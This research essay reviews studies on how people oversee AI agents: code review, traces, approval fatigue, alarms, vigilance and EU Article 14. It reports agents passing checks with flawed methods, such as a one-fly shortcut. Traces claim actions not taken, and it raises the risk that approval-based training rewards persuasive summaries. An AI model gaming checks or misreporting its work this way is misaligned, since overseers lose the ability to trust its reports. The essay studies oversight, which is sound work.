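Someone who starts a single AI agent may end up supervising many, because an agent can hand parts of its task to other agents while it runs. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) argue that opacity and delegation add to the supervisor's load and leave less time to intervene, though they didn't measure either effect.

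METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 on a cybersecurity test at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. If a supervisor took an average of 20 seconds to read each one, she would need:

70,000 × 20 seconds = 1,400,000 seconds ≈ 390 hours

This is nearly ten 40-hour weeks, or about 14 if she spends only 70% of her working time reading. Twenty seconds is also probably too short for anything but a short file, and it leaves no time to work out how the messages relate to each other.

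She might instead try to check each agent. If each check took only 20 seconds, the fan-out formula implies that every agent would have to run safely by itself for about 6.7 hours between checks.

Reading a random 1% of the messages would take just under four hours. But if only ten of the 70,000 showed a problem, she would have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one.

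## How well do people oversee AI agents that work out of sight?

People also miss an agent's mistakes when they have little to review at once. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with programming skills a single AI agent that wrote one short piece of code at a time. The participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects in its work.

### Code that passed its checks

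Each person did six Python programming tasks, such as working out what each member owed after refunds and cancellations. The agent wrote its code straight into the file. People could then read the code, change it, try it on their own examples or question the agent. Before handing it in, they had to run automatic checks whose contents they couldn't see. The researchers had told them these checks covered only basic functions, so code could pass and still be wrong.

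In two tasks the code was correct. In two others it had an obvious defect, so the checks failed and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the checks but broke one of the requirements. In one task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund for the same member would, because the total should be zero.

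The table shows how far people got with the silent defects.

| What the person did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, for example by asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
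| Fixed the defect | 28 |

People nearly always did more than the required checks. But in 29 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived, they never tested any particular requirement.

People did three tasks, saw how their solutions had done, and then did three more. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects before the feedback and 18 of 35 after it. The share who did something beyond the required checks stayed at about 92%, but the share who recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%. One person said that failing a task they had thought went well "made me think there might be a trap in the questions."

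People don't get such a report after every third task in everyday work, so the first round is probably the better guide to how well they supervise there. Even that result may overstate their performance, because four of the six pieces of code were faulty, and people are usually more alert when faults are common. On the other hand, the tasks were short and unimportant, and one person admitted making less effort for that reason. The result also depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. People fixed 75% of the refund defects but only 8% of those in a task about merging overlapping class times.

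Skill in Python helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

### Can anyone tell when a person is overseeing well?

People often couldn't tell when they had left a silent defect in the code. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left one, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, and seeing their first-round results did not make their confidence more accurate.

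Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful. The ratings averaged 4.1 for defects they fixed and 3.5 for defects they missed. But Dissanayake and colleagues found the ratings informative mainly for comparing tasks done by the same person. Someone who always rated herself highly was not necessarily more thorough than someone who gave herself low ratings.

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone to fixing the defect. When they caught the defect, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% against 43%), presumably because they were reading or thinking. An employer who judged supervisors by how much they typed might therefore reward the wrong people.

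Eye movements did not reliably show whether people had caught a silent defect. Across all the silent defects, people's eyes fixed on fewer points per minute when they caught the defect (147) than when they missed it (167). But among the 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other, the difference was reversed. Heart and breathing measures from a smartwatch did not differ between caught and missed defects, or even between correct and faulty code, though these were averages over whole tasks and could have hidden brief changes. Participants also filled in the NASA-TLX after each task, but the paper doesn't report the ratings, so it doesn't show whether good oversight felt like harder work.

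### Does a visible failure make people more careful?

In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before the experiment, one user recalled that an AI system had cited an article that didn't exist, and said this "snapped me out of it". In the experiment, people fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure. When the agent did one task correctly between the failure and the defect, they fixed only 1 of 11.

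This looks as if a single success made people relax again, but the numbers don't quite fit that explanation. People fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If a failure only made them more careful temporarily, they should have returned to about 39%, not dropped to 9%. The 11 tasks also came from just six people, so some of the drop is probably due to chance or to those six people. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but they call the finding suggestive, which seems right. Overall, people did no better after a visible failure than before one.

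### Reviewing an agent's trace

A programmer can at least run the code, but someone who sends an agent to find information on the web often has only its answer and its trace. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people use such traces with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Eight people took part in both of the first two.

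In the first study, people ran three tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked. They and the agent got one of nine pizza orders wrong, along with five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve comparisons between annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. In six of the aquarium tasks, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed this, but none of them got the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the person read in the trace that the agent had added three items to the basket and believed it, although the basket held only two.

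People complained that the trace was long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three kinds of summary, each with the full trace still available. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A short text described the answer and linked each claim to a screenshot. A "specification" listed the assumptions the agent had made and the task's requirements, with a tick beside each requirement it had met. For the buyer, an assumption might be that she doesn't need the old machine taken away, and a requirement might be "no wider than 60 cm".

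When the agent's answer was wrong, people noticed 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. But each summary was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. The specification also took the longest to use, because people kept returning to the full trace to see how the pieces fitted together.

For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the trace, so that clicking a requirement led to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new people judged eight answers, half of which were wrong, using this display for four and the ordinary trace for the other four.

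| Measure | Ordinary trace | Redesigned trace |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

All of these differences are uncertain because so few people took part. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved includes zero, and the interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes it.

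The small gain in accuracy came entirely from people accepting two more right answers. The published figures imply that people made 35 correct judgements out of 48 with the ordinary trace and 37 with the redesigned one, but accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either. As with the bar charts in the vehicle experiment, showing people more information made them more likely to accept right answers but no better at catching wrong ones.

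The ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers added them by hand, ticking every requirement that had been met according to the agent's own trace. One participant noticed that the display seemed "100% confident". The study could also have hidden a real benefit, because people were free to use a browser and many did the task themselves, which would have made the two displays matter less.

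### Why a reasonable process misleads reviewers

When people in the second study accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." That was probably true, but an agent can make a sensible plan and then misread a price, skip half a page or fill a gap with a guess, and a summary of its steps doesn't show these mistakes.

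A check is useful only if a wrong result is much less likely to pass it than a right one. Suppose, with invented figures, that the buyer's agent picks a suitable machine 70% of the time. Its process looks reasonable in 95% of the cases where the machine is suitable and in 80% of the cases where it isn't. Among 1,000 orders, 665 suitable and 240 unsuitable ones would then look reasonable, so the chance that a reasonable-looking order is right is:

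665 ÷ (665 + 240) = 73%

| Check that the order passes | Passes if right | Passes if wrong | Chance that the order is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 70% |
| The process looks reasonable | 95% | 80% | 73% |
| The width and price match the manufacturer's and shop's own pages | 99% | 10% | 96% |

The supervisor learns a great deal from comparing two numbers with a separate source, but almost nothing from reading the process, even though the reading may have taken several minutes and made her feel much surer.

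Supervisors can also miss errors when they check only an agent's result. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research organisation Data & Society, describes a case from their fieldwork in a biology laboratory that tests how well AI agents do routine analyses. In one test, an agent had to work out how fast a group of fruit flies moved when a light was on and when it was off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. By chance, that fly moved at close to the group's average speed, so the answer passed the laboratory's test. The lead scientist called it "numerically right but methodologically wrong." With another group of flies, the same shortcut could have given a wrong answer.

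The team caught this by comparing a specific step with the method they had required. The people who misjudged Magentic-UI's answers had mostly asked whether the overall process made sense. Reading the process can therefore be worthwhile if the supervisor knows which steps the result depends on and checks whether the agent carried them out.

This takes knowledge of the subject, and even an expert's check may cover less than it seems to. The same scientist had a quick way to test an analysis of how flies walk. A fly's left and right legs alternate, so if the two lines on the graph don't alternate, the agent has probably plotted the wrong data. But this check would miss another error he described, in which the agent confuses a programming language that numbers video frames from zero with one that numbers them from one. Every label then moves by one frame, and the graph still looks fine.

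Reading everything doesn't solve the problem either, even for a small task. Passi and Singh describe five agents that exchanged 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents.

### How developers check their agents' work

Laboratory participants supervise an agent because a researcher asks them to. To find out what people do in their own jobs, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Nearly all of the developers used agents several times a week.

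The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. Some restricted it, for instance by listing files it must never delete. Many also planned the work with the agent and divided it into small pieces, partly to make it easier to review. One had learned "as a hard lesson" not to leave an agent alone with a large project, because it would make a technical decision in one part and contradict it hours later.

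The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never followed its reasoning. When they noticed trouble, it was often from an indirect sign, such as an unusually long run. Correcting the agent halfway through didn't work well, and one developer found it better to stop, rewrite the instructions and start again. Paying so little attention may have been reasonable because the tasks were small and soon finished, but it would be riskier with an agent that runs for hours.

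The developers did most of their checking after the agent had finished, and they checked more when more was at stake. One developer working on part of a larger system said, "I read every single line." Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. The developers also used four shortcuts to save time.

One approach was to review the agent's plan and assume that the agent had followed it. In the laboratory's fruit fly example, that assumption would have been wrong, because the plan was fine but the agent skipped a step.

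Some people also treated passed tests as proof that the code was correct. Several developers pointed out that this works only if the tests are good. The silent defects in the programming experiment all passed the required checks, and in the six tasks where people relied on those checks alone, they missed the defect every time. If an agent misunderstands the task, the tests it writes may contain the same mistake.

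Developers also skimmed the code and the agent's summaries for anything odd. Skimming can reveal a missing file, but not a line that looks normal and does the wrong thing.

The last shortcut was to trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects. One developer had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding the code "looked legit." This shortcut is the most worrying of the four, because people rely on the agent most where they are least able to catch its mistakes. Another developer gave the same task to two agents and felt safer if they agreed. Agreement is good evidence if the agents make mistakes independently, but much weaker if both misread the same ambiguous instruction.

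Twelve of the developers worked for the same company as the researchers, and all of them chose to talk about oversight, so they may well be more careful than most. The interviews show which shortcuts exist but not how many mistakes get through as a result.

### Approval requests and tired reviewers

Many agents also ask for permission before they act, so the person doesn't have to watch them. But according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), the repeated requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

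Suppose the buyer's agent asks her whether it may open a shop's page, accept its cookies, sort the machines by price and add one to the basket. She says yes each time, because nothing is wrong. The next request, to pay, looks like all the others. To answer it properly, she would have to know what the agent has done so far, what it plans to do next and what could go wrong, and she can learn very little of that from a short question with two buttons. People who tested Magentic-UI also wanted to be able to suggest something else when it called them back to approve an action, instead of just accepting or refusing.

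The share of requests that people approve is a poor measure of how well they oversee an agent. If one request in 100 is harmful, a perfect supervisor approves 99% of requests and someone who never reads them approves 100%. Even a user who approves 99% may have refused the wrong ones. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors among an agent's outputs and seeing whether the supervisor catches them. This would give much more direct evidence.

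Reviewing finished work can be tiring as well. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they understood an agent's code less well than their own, and that they had to review it again each time the agent fixed something, because it might have changed other parts too. If every version has the same chance of needing another fix, then on average:

number of reviews = 1 ÷ (1 − chance that a version needs another fix)

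If each version has a 50% chance of needing another revision, a developer reviews two versions on average. If the chance is 75%, she reviews four, which takes 80 minutes at 20 minutes per review. She may be tempted to read the fourth version less closely than the first, although it could contain a new mistake.

Repeated verification adds to cognitive load and can contribute to fatigue, according to Dissanayake and colleagues, who cite *When Help Hurts*, a 2026 paper by Fan and colleagues about AI coding assistants. The workers who reported "AI brain fry" described something similar in other jobs. But in the programming experiment, people caught more defects in the second half of the session than in the first. If they were tiring, the effect was smaller than the benefit of learning what to look for. The experiment had only six short tasks, so it is a poor test of the effects of reviewing for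 a day or a month.

### Do agents push people out of the loop?

Mitchell and colleagues think the problem is more serious than tedious approval requests. They argue that because an agent acts, some of its mistakes can't be undone, so people have to supervise it while it works instead of checking the result afterward. But agents produce information faster than people can follow it, and their designers mostly display what the system can easily show instead of what a supervisor needs to notice. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer" and that, as in Bainbridge's ironies, the person becomes less able to step in as the agent becomes more capable.

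Mitchell and colleagues add that the agent may get worse along with its supervisor. Developers can use people's approvals to train or evaluate their systems. If a tired supervisor approves whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training rewards the agent for writing summaries that way, which makes it harder for her to notice problems. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever developers treat approval as a sign that the work was correct. They present this as a possibility and offer no measurements of it.

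Earlier research on automation provides good support for the claim that people lose track of their agents, and the newer studies fit it fairly well. The developers hardly ever watched their agents work, people testing Magentic-UI found its trace hard to return to, and programmers actively checked code but didn't check what mattered.

The claim that overseeing agents damages people's abilities is much less certain. Much of the evidence for it concerns people who had AI do a task for them, such as writing an essay, which is different from supervising an agent. A supervisor who reads code closely might even learn from it. In the programming experiment, people became better at oversight within a single session once they had seen their results. But people who were more skilled in Python caught more defects, while those with more experience of agents did not. So if developers do lose their programming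 skills by delegating, as one user in the earlier interviews felt was happening, they may well become worse supervisors too. Researchers would have to follow the same people for months or years to find out.

Samir Passi co-wrote this position paper, the developer interview study and the report on the biology laboratory, so agreement among the three papers is weaker support than agreement among three separate groups would be.

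Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They answer that people evaluate a search result before acting on it, whereas an agent acts by itself, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The first reply is good, but it applies mainly to agents that can do something irreversible. If an agent only looks things up, people can still evaluate its answer before using it.

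They also reject the idea that better alignment, meaning agents that more reliably do what people want, will make oversight unnecessary. Different people want different things, so even a very capable agent has to guess. In the aquarium task, for example, the price depended on whether the visitor lived in Washington State, and the agent assumed that the visitor did not. Only two of the 12 people noticed. A more reliable agent might ask, but somebody would still have to tell it the answer.

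### Is it sensible to check selectively?

A stronger objection is that nobody should try to supervise everything. Passi and Singh point out that agents lose much of their value if people have to review every action. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the developers' shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. The calculation of a check's value also supports this objection, because a lower risk of failure makes each check less valuable.

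On this view, a supervisor can get worse at catching mistakes while the results improve. Suppose a buyer supervises an agent that gets 10 orders in 100 wrong, and she catches half of the mistakes, which leaves five. A newer agent gets only two wrong, but she has become so used to its success that she catches just 10% of its mistakes, which leaves an average of 1.8. She is further out of the loop but still better off, unless the newer agent's mistakes do nearly three times as much damage, which could happen if she also lets it do riskier things.

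So Mitchell and colleagues would have to show both that people catch a smaller share of mistakes and that better agents don't make up for this by making fewer. Neither the programming experiment nor the trace studies can settle the second point, because the researchers decided how many of the results would be wrong.

But selective checking works only if people check the right things, and the evidence on that is less encouraging. Programmers were confident about the silent defects they missed, and the automatic checks passed. People using Magentic-UI found the process reasonable when the answer was wrong. Because silent failures look like good work, someone who checks only what seems suspicious will tend not to check them.

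It makes more sense to check the purchases where a mistake would do the most harm. Suppose the buyer's agent makes 100 purchases. She would lose 600 minutes to a mistake on any of the 10 appliances and 60 minutes to a mistake on any of the 90 smaller items. If every purchase is equally likely to go wrong, the appliances account for 6,000 of the 11,400 minutes at risk, so checking only them covers 53% of the possible loss with a tenth of the checks. She doesn't have to guess which orders contain a mistake or trust the agent's reports about its own work.

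The developers who read every line of important code but let the agent run freely on prototypes did much the same. But this approach depends on the supervisor knowing what is at stake, which she may not if the agent shares her data without telling her.

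## What makes supervision less demanding without making it weaker?

A buyer who checks only the most expensive purchases her automated agent makes can ignore the agent the rest of the time. This saves effort because she knows in advance which purchases need her attention. When she doesn't know, the system may be able to alert her to them.

### Cues that tell people when to look

Edward Hitchcock and his colleagues tested warning cues on a simulated air traffic control display, where people had to spot planes on a collision course. In the first experiment, from 1999, described by Warm and colleagues, some people received a reliable warning before each collision course appeared. They detected collision courses at a steady rate throughout the watch, while the detection rate of people without warnings fell considerably. Hitchcock's team reasoned that people who receive reliable warnings can save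 their mental resources between warnings.

A second experiment, from 2003, tested less reliable cues. The display changed every two seconds and showed each set of planes for 0.3 seconds. A recorded voice said "look" when a collision course was due within the next ten seconds. The cues were 100% reliable for one group, 80% for another and 40% for a third, and the researchers told each group which to expect. A fourth group had no cues. Over 40 minutes, detections held steady only in the group with perfect cues. By the end, that group detected the most collision courses, followed by the 80% group, the 40% group and the group without cues. Blood flow on the right side of the brain followed the same order by the end, but only when the planes were faint, so it gives limited support to the idea that cues save mental resources.

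Joel Warm, who worked on the study, warned in the University of Cincinnati's *The Hard Work of Vigilance Can Improve on Cue* that cues have to be highly reliable or they "may offer no real benefit". The results were a little more favorable to imperfect cues than that, but his warning fits the proposed mechanism. A cue without a fault takes only the time the watcher needs to look, but if a fault can occur without a cue, she can't safely rest at all.

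Software can reliably alert a buyer when her agent is about to pay or send her phone number to a shop. She can rest between alerts because no payment will go through without one. She still has to check the order at each alert, because no software can perfectly detect the agent's mistakes, and any that could would be able to prevent them. The alerts also have to be rare, because people stop reading approval requests when they get too many.

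A cue can also save a supervisor time by including what she needs to know. Langer and colleagues report on a working group that considered a remote supervisor who receives requests from self-driving cars in critical situations. The group wanted each request to include the vehicle's type and location, the reason for the request and the possible courses of action. The time a supervisor needs to catch up limits how many systems she can supervise, and this information should shorten that time.

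### When most alarms are false

An alarm that looks for mistakes has to guess. Suppose the landlady's agents take 1,000 actions in a month, of which 10 are faulty. Her alarm catches 90% of the faults and wrongly flags 5% of the sound actions:

correct flags = 10 × 0.90 = 9

false flags = 990 × 0.05 ≈ 50

share of flags that are correct = 9 ÷ 58.5 ≈ 15%

The supervisor has to review about 59 actions instead of 1,000. At two minutes each, that takes about two hours instead of 33. But only about one flag in seven points to a real fault, and one of the ten faults goes unflagged.

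Most of the flags are false because sound actions outnumber faulty ones by 99 to 1. According to *Humans and Automation*, designers often don't consider how rare a problem is when they decide how many false alarms to accept in order to miss fewer problems. These false alarms commonly lead people to neglect the automation.

This is how people develop alarm fatigue, responding less and less to an alarm that is usually wrong. The landlady's next ten flags have about a 19% chance of all being false, so she will often check a long run of them and find nothing. If she dismisses half of the flags unread, she will catch at most 4.5 of the ten faults on average, even though the alarm works as well as before.

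She could set the alarm to a stricter criterion, so that it flags only 1% of sound actions. With the same sensitivity, it would then catch about 73% of the faults, by the signal detection formula.

| Situation, per 1,000 actions | Flags | Share that are correct | Faults never flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 faults, original alarm | 59 | 15% | 1 |
| 10 faults, stricter alarm | 17 | 42% | 2.7 |
| 1 fault, original alarm | 51 | 2% | 0.1 |

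The stricter alarm misses more faults, but if she reads all 17 of its flags, she can catch about seven faults, more than she catches when she ignores half of the original alarm's flags. If her agents improve and make only one mistake in 1,000 actions (last row of the table), the original alarm produces nearly as many flags as before, and almost all of them are false. A more reliable agent can therefore make alarm fatigue worse unless somebody adjusts the alarm.

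The landlady may also stop looking at anything the alarm hasn't flagged. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey distinguish compliance (responding when an alarm sounds) from reliance (taking no precautions while it is silent). Several studies suggest that false alarms and missed faults affect compliance and reliance differently, though researchers still debate whether the two are independent.

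### How reliable does an aid have to be?

In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon reviewed experiments on imperfect aids and estimated that an aid stops helping when its reliability falls below about 70%. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis more rigorously for the US Federal Aviation Administration, using 12 studies that compared people with and without an aid. They found that more reliable aids helped more, and they estimated the threshold at 65%. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%, so neither figure is a precise limit.

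*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reports that an aid can be worse than none because people may keep depending on it when they would do better to ignore it. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley found that aids with 85% or 96% reliability improved detection, but one with 60% reliability did not. They also note that people in recent studies fell well short of the best performance possible with their aids.

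The 70% rule is hard to apply to the landlady's alarm because reliability here means the share of all cases that an aid gets right, including those where it correctly stays silent. Her alarm is 95% reliable by that measure, but only 15% if she leaves out the correct silences. Rein and colleagues had the same difficulty with Conflict Probe, a program that warns air traffic controllers when planes may come too close. Its reliability was above 65% when they counted all of its correct silences and below that when they counted none. They also looked for a minimum share of alerts that must be real, but the data were too noisy. The landlady would learn more by comparing how many faults she catches, and how quickly, with and without the alarm.

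A graded alarm might let her keep the higher catch rate without treating every flag alike. It could label the 17 strongest flags "probable" and the other 42 "possible". About 42% of the probable flags and 4% of the possible ones would be correct, so she could read the probable ones at once and the rest when she has time.

The evidence on grading is mixed. The graded alarms described earlier helped people who had another task to do at the same time. But *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes experiments from 2017 and 2019 by Bartlett and McCarley in which people judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots. An aid told them how strong the evidence was, as a rating, a percentage or odds such as 39 to 1. None of these formats helped them use the aid better, possibly because they had to judge every image anyway, so the grades couldn't reduce how many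 they had to look at.

### Breaks and rotation

Supervisors who have to keep watching can at least take breaks, which helped in experiments by Mackworth and by Helton and Russell. Sharpe and Tyndall, in *Designing for human attention*, report that guidelines for air traffic controllers now require breaks at intervals based on vigilance research. Some hospitals also flag cases for a second review if staff completed them when lapses are more likely.

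Sharpe and Tyndall argue that perfect sustained attention is biologically impossible, so designers should plan for lapses instead of demanding that people avoid them. The advice is sensible, but their essay gives no figures for how many errors breaks have prevented. They also describe an experiment that complicates the case for breaks. When researchers told tired participants that the time left in the task depended on their performance, accuracy returned to its initial level, so at least some of the decline must have come from lost motivation.

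Breaks take more working time when somebody has to take over, because the new supervisor needs time to catch up. If she needs 5 minutes before every half-hour watch, the job requires 17% more working time. If she needs 15 minutes, as some of the process operators Bainbridge described did, it requires 50% more. Hour-long watches would halve this extra time, but much of the decline in vigilance happens in the first half-hour. Frequent rotation therefore works better for jobs where the current state is easy to grasp, such as watching one screen for one kind of signal, than for jobs where the supervisor has to follow a long process.

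Rotation also doesn't make a hidden fault visible. A new officer took over the watch on the Royal Majesty about two hours before the grounding, and he trusted the same wrong position as the officer before him.

### Practising with failures

Supervisors are most vulnerable to a system's first failure, because nothing in their experience has prepared them for it. Bahner and colleagues tried exposing people to failures during training. In their study, 24 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life support system, helped by an automated aid that raised an alarm and diagnosed the cause when something broke. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, it also missed two of the ten faults during training.

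The students then worked for 100 minutes. The first time the aid missed a fault, 80% of those who had only been warned (about 8 of 10) missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures in training (about 2 of 11). The groups were small, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the difference is unlikely to be chance. When the aid missed another fault later, the two groups did about equally well (22% and 18% missed it), apparently because the first group had learned from the earlier failure what the others had learned in training.

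The training did not carry over to a different kind of failure. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, about three-quarters of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment, Manzey, Bahner and Hüper had instead exposed people to wrong diagnoses during training. Those people checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not look more often for faults while the alarm was silent. Training would therefore have to include each kind of failure that matters, which is feasible for a machine with a few known faults but difficult for an AI agent, whose next mistake may be new.

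In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested how 88 students responded to wrong diagnoses from an automated aid. Half of the students encountered a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When the aid made its final mistake, 2 of these 44 students followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen it fail. Of the 11 who followed it, 5 had looked at all the information they needed to recognise the mistake. In interviews straight afterwards, 4 of those 5 seemed to have taken in little of what they had looked at. Telling them to check more would not have helped, because they had already checked everything relevant.

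Experiencing a failure can therefore reduce automation bias for the rest of a session, even if, as *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded, training cannot prevent it. But failure training doesn't make supervision less demanding. In the first experiment, trained students missed fewer faults because they did more work. They looked up information 19 times a minute while the alarm was silent, compared with 14 times for the others. Planting known errors in an agent's output, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, would add similar work, but it would keep supervisors' experience of failure recent.

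### Adaptive automation

Another approach is adaptive automation, which can take over part of a task when the supervisor is overloaded and hand it back later. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025), a meta-analysis presented at the AHFE conference, pooled 35 studies that compared adaptive automation with fixed automation or manual control. The effects are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Average benefit | 95% confidence interval |
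|---|---|---|
| Lower workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |

These figures are best treated as rough estimates. All three intervals have exactly the same width, which would be a strange coincidence for outcomes that different sets of studies measured in different ways. The comparison also groups fixed automation and manual control together as the alternative to adaptive automation. It would be no surprise if people found adaptive automation easier than doing everything by hand, but that wouldn't tell a designer whether to prefer it to fixed automation.

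The benefits of changing the automation seem to depend on what triggers the change. Johnson found the largest benefits when systems responded to the person's state, such as signs of high workload, and smaller ones when they responded to events such as a fault. The benefits were smallest and least consistent when systems responded to poor performance. In some experiments, these changes increased workload, fatigue and anxiety, perhaps because people felt the machine was correcting them. Johnson recommends showing people when and why the automation changes, and letting them override it quickly.

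Adaptive automation can also give people more to do. Di Flumeri (2019) used brain signals to monitor air traffic controllers' vigilance and adapt the automation, which kept the controllers more involved in their task. It is unknown whether this would preserve their skills over the years. None of the studies in the meta-analysis measured long-term skill, and the two that tested people's manual performance afterwards had mixed results.

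### Asking for a judgement first

A system can also keep the supervisor involved by asking for her judgement before it shows its own answer. For example, the buyer's agent might ask what total she expects to pay and how wide the machine can be, and only then display the order. She would have to think about her requirements instead of reading an order that looks reasonable. This should help if Endsley and Kiris are right that people lose awareness when they process information passively.

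But people who form their own judgement first may still misjudge what the agent produces. In Zhang, Guo and Li's privacy survey, participants wrote their own reply before judging the agent's, and many still accepted a reply that gave away more than their own. The survey didn't test whether prompting people for their own judgement first helps, and the researchers didn't ask participants which details they were willing to share. That specific question might have worked better than having them write a whole reply.

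The question also has to require some thought. Copying the machine's width into a box might achieve as little as the log-keeping that Bainbridge criticised. A question about whether the machine will fit under the counter, with the manufacturer's page open beside it, would be harder to answer without thinking.

Such prompts are meant to add work, so they are better suited to a few high-stakes decisions than to everything an agent does. If each takes 20 seconds, using them for all 100 of the buyer's purchases would take 33 minutes, compared with just over three for the 10 appliances alone.

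### Showing where the data comes from

These remedies don't help much if the supervisor checks one wrong figure against another from the same source. A display of data sources would show her where each important figure comes from, how old it is and whether it matches an independent source. The table gives invented messages for cases from earlier sections.

| Case | Possible message |
|---|---|
| Royal Majesty | "Position is an estimate: no satellite signal for 30 hours" |
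| Flight 1951 | "Autothrottle is using the left altimeter: −8 feet. Right altimeter: 1,950 feet" |
| The buyer's order | "Product rating comes from the seller's own page" |
| The buyer's privacy | "Phone number sent to three shops" |

Each message is a sentence people can read in seconds, and it replaces an inference they failed to make or had no way to make. It seems very likely that the first message would have helped the ship's officers, though no one can test this.

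Experiments on related displays are less conclusive. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes two studies in which people also saw which conditions the system was unsure about, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. This could help them accept correct advice more often. But people who learn that an input is doubtful still have to work out whether that matters for the decision.

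The display should also draw on information that doesn't depend on the automated system's own account. In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, Hallsworth recalls that during the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, an indicator showed a critical valve as closed when it was stuck open. He also warns that a language model can produce a careful, convincing description of its own certainty and still be wrong. Asking the buyer's agent whether its sources are sound is therefore a poor substitute for opening them.

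If an agent uses 50 sources, perhaps nobody will read a full list of them. The display could show only sources that are old, missing or in conflict, but somebody would then have to decide how large a conflict must be to count. The landlady faced the same choice between false alarms and missed faults.

### Too much to do and too little

Supervisors with too much to do need less work, such as fewer agents to watch, fewer flags or shorter summaries. Doing part of the task by hand would add to their load, but supervisors with too little to do need extra work of this kind. Another layer of automation would give those supervisors even less reason to pay attention.

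Hallsworth points out that the same person can have both problems on the same day. The landlady's five agents might all finish at nine in the morning, leaving her with hours of orders to review. In the afternoon, one agent might work quietly for three hours and need her only once, when it is about to order the wrong kitchen. By then she may be too tired from the morning to care. For the first problem, Hallsworth suggests limiting how many AI systems one person supervises and protecting time without any supervision. For the second, Hallsworth suggests deliberate practice of the automated task.

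She could also put off the less urgent reviews until the afternoon, which would give her less to do in the morning and more to keep her occupied later. This requires no extra staff, but it works only for orders that can wait.

Adaptive automation could in principle reduce both boredom and overload by giving a supervisor work when she is bored and taking it away when she is busy. But neither slow responses nor pupil size reliably distinguishes the two states, and a system that mistook boredom for overload would take away the little work she had. The number of items waiting for her would be a cruder but less ambiguous measure.

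### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk AI systems, which include many of those that employers use to screen job applicants. Under Article 14, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to:

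- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse its output, or stop the system

These duties don't apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

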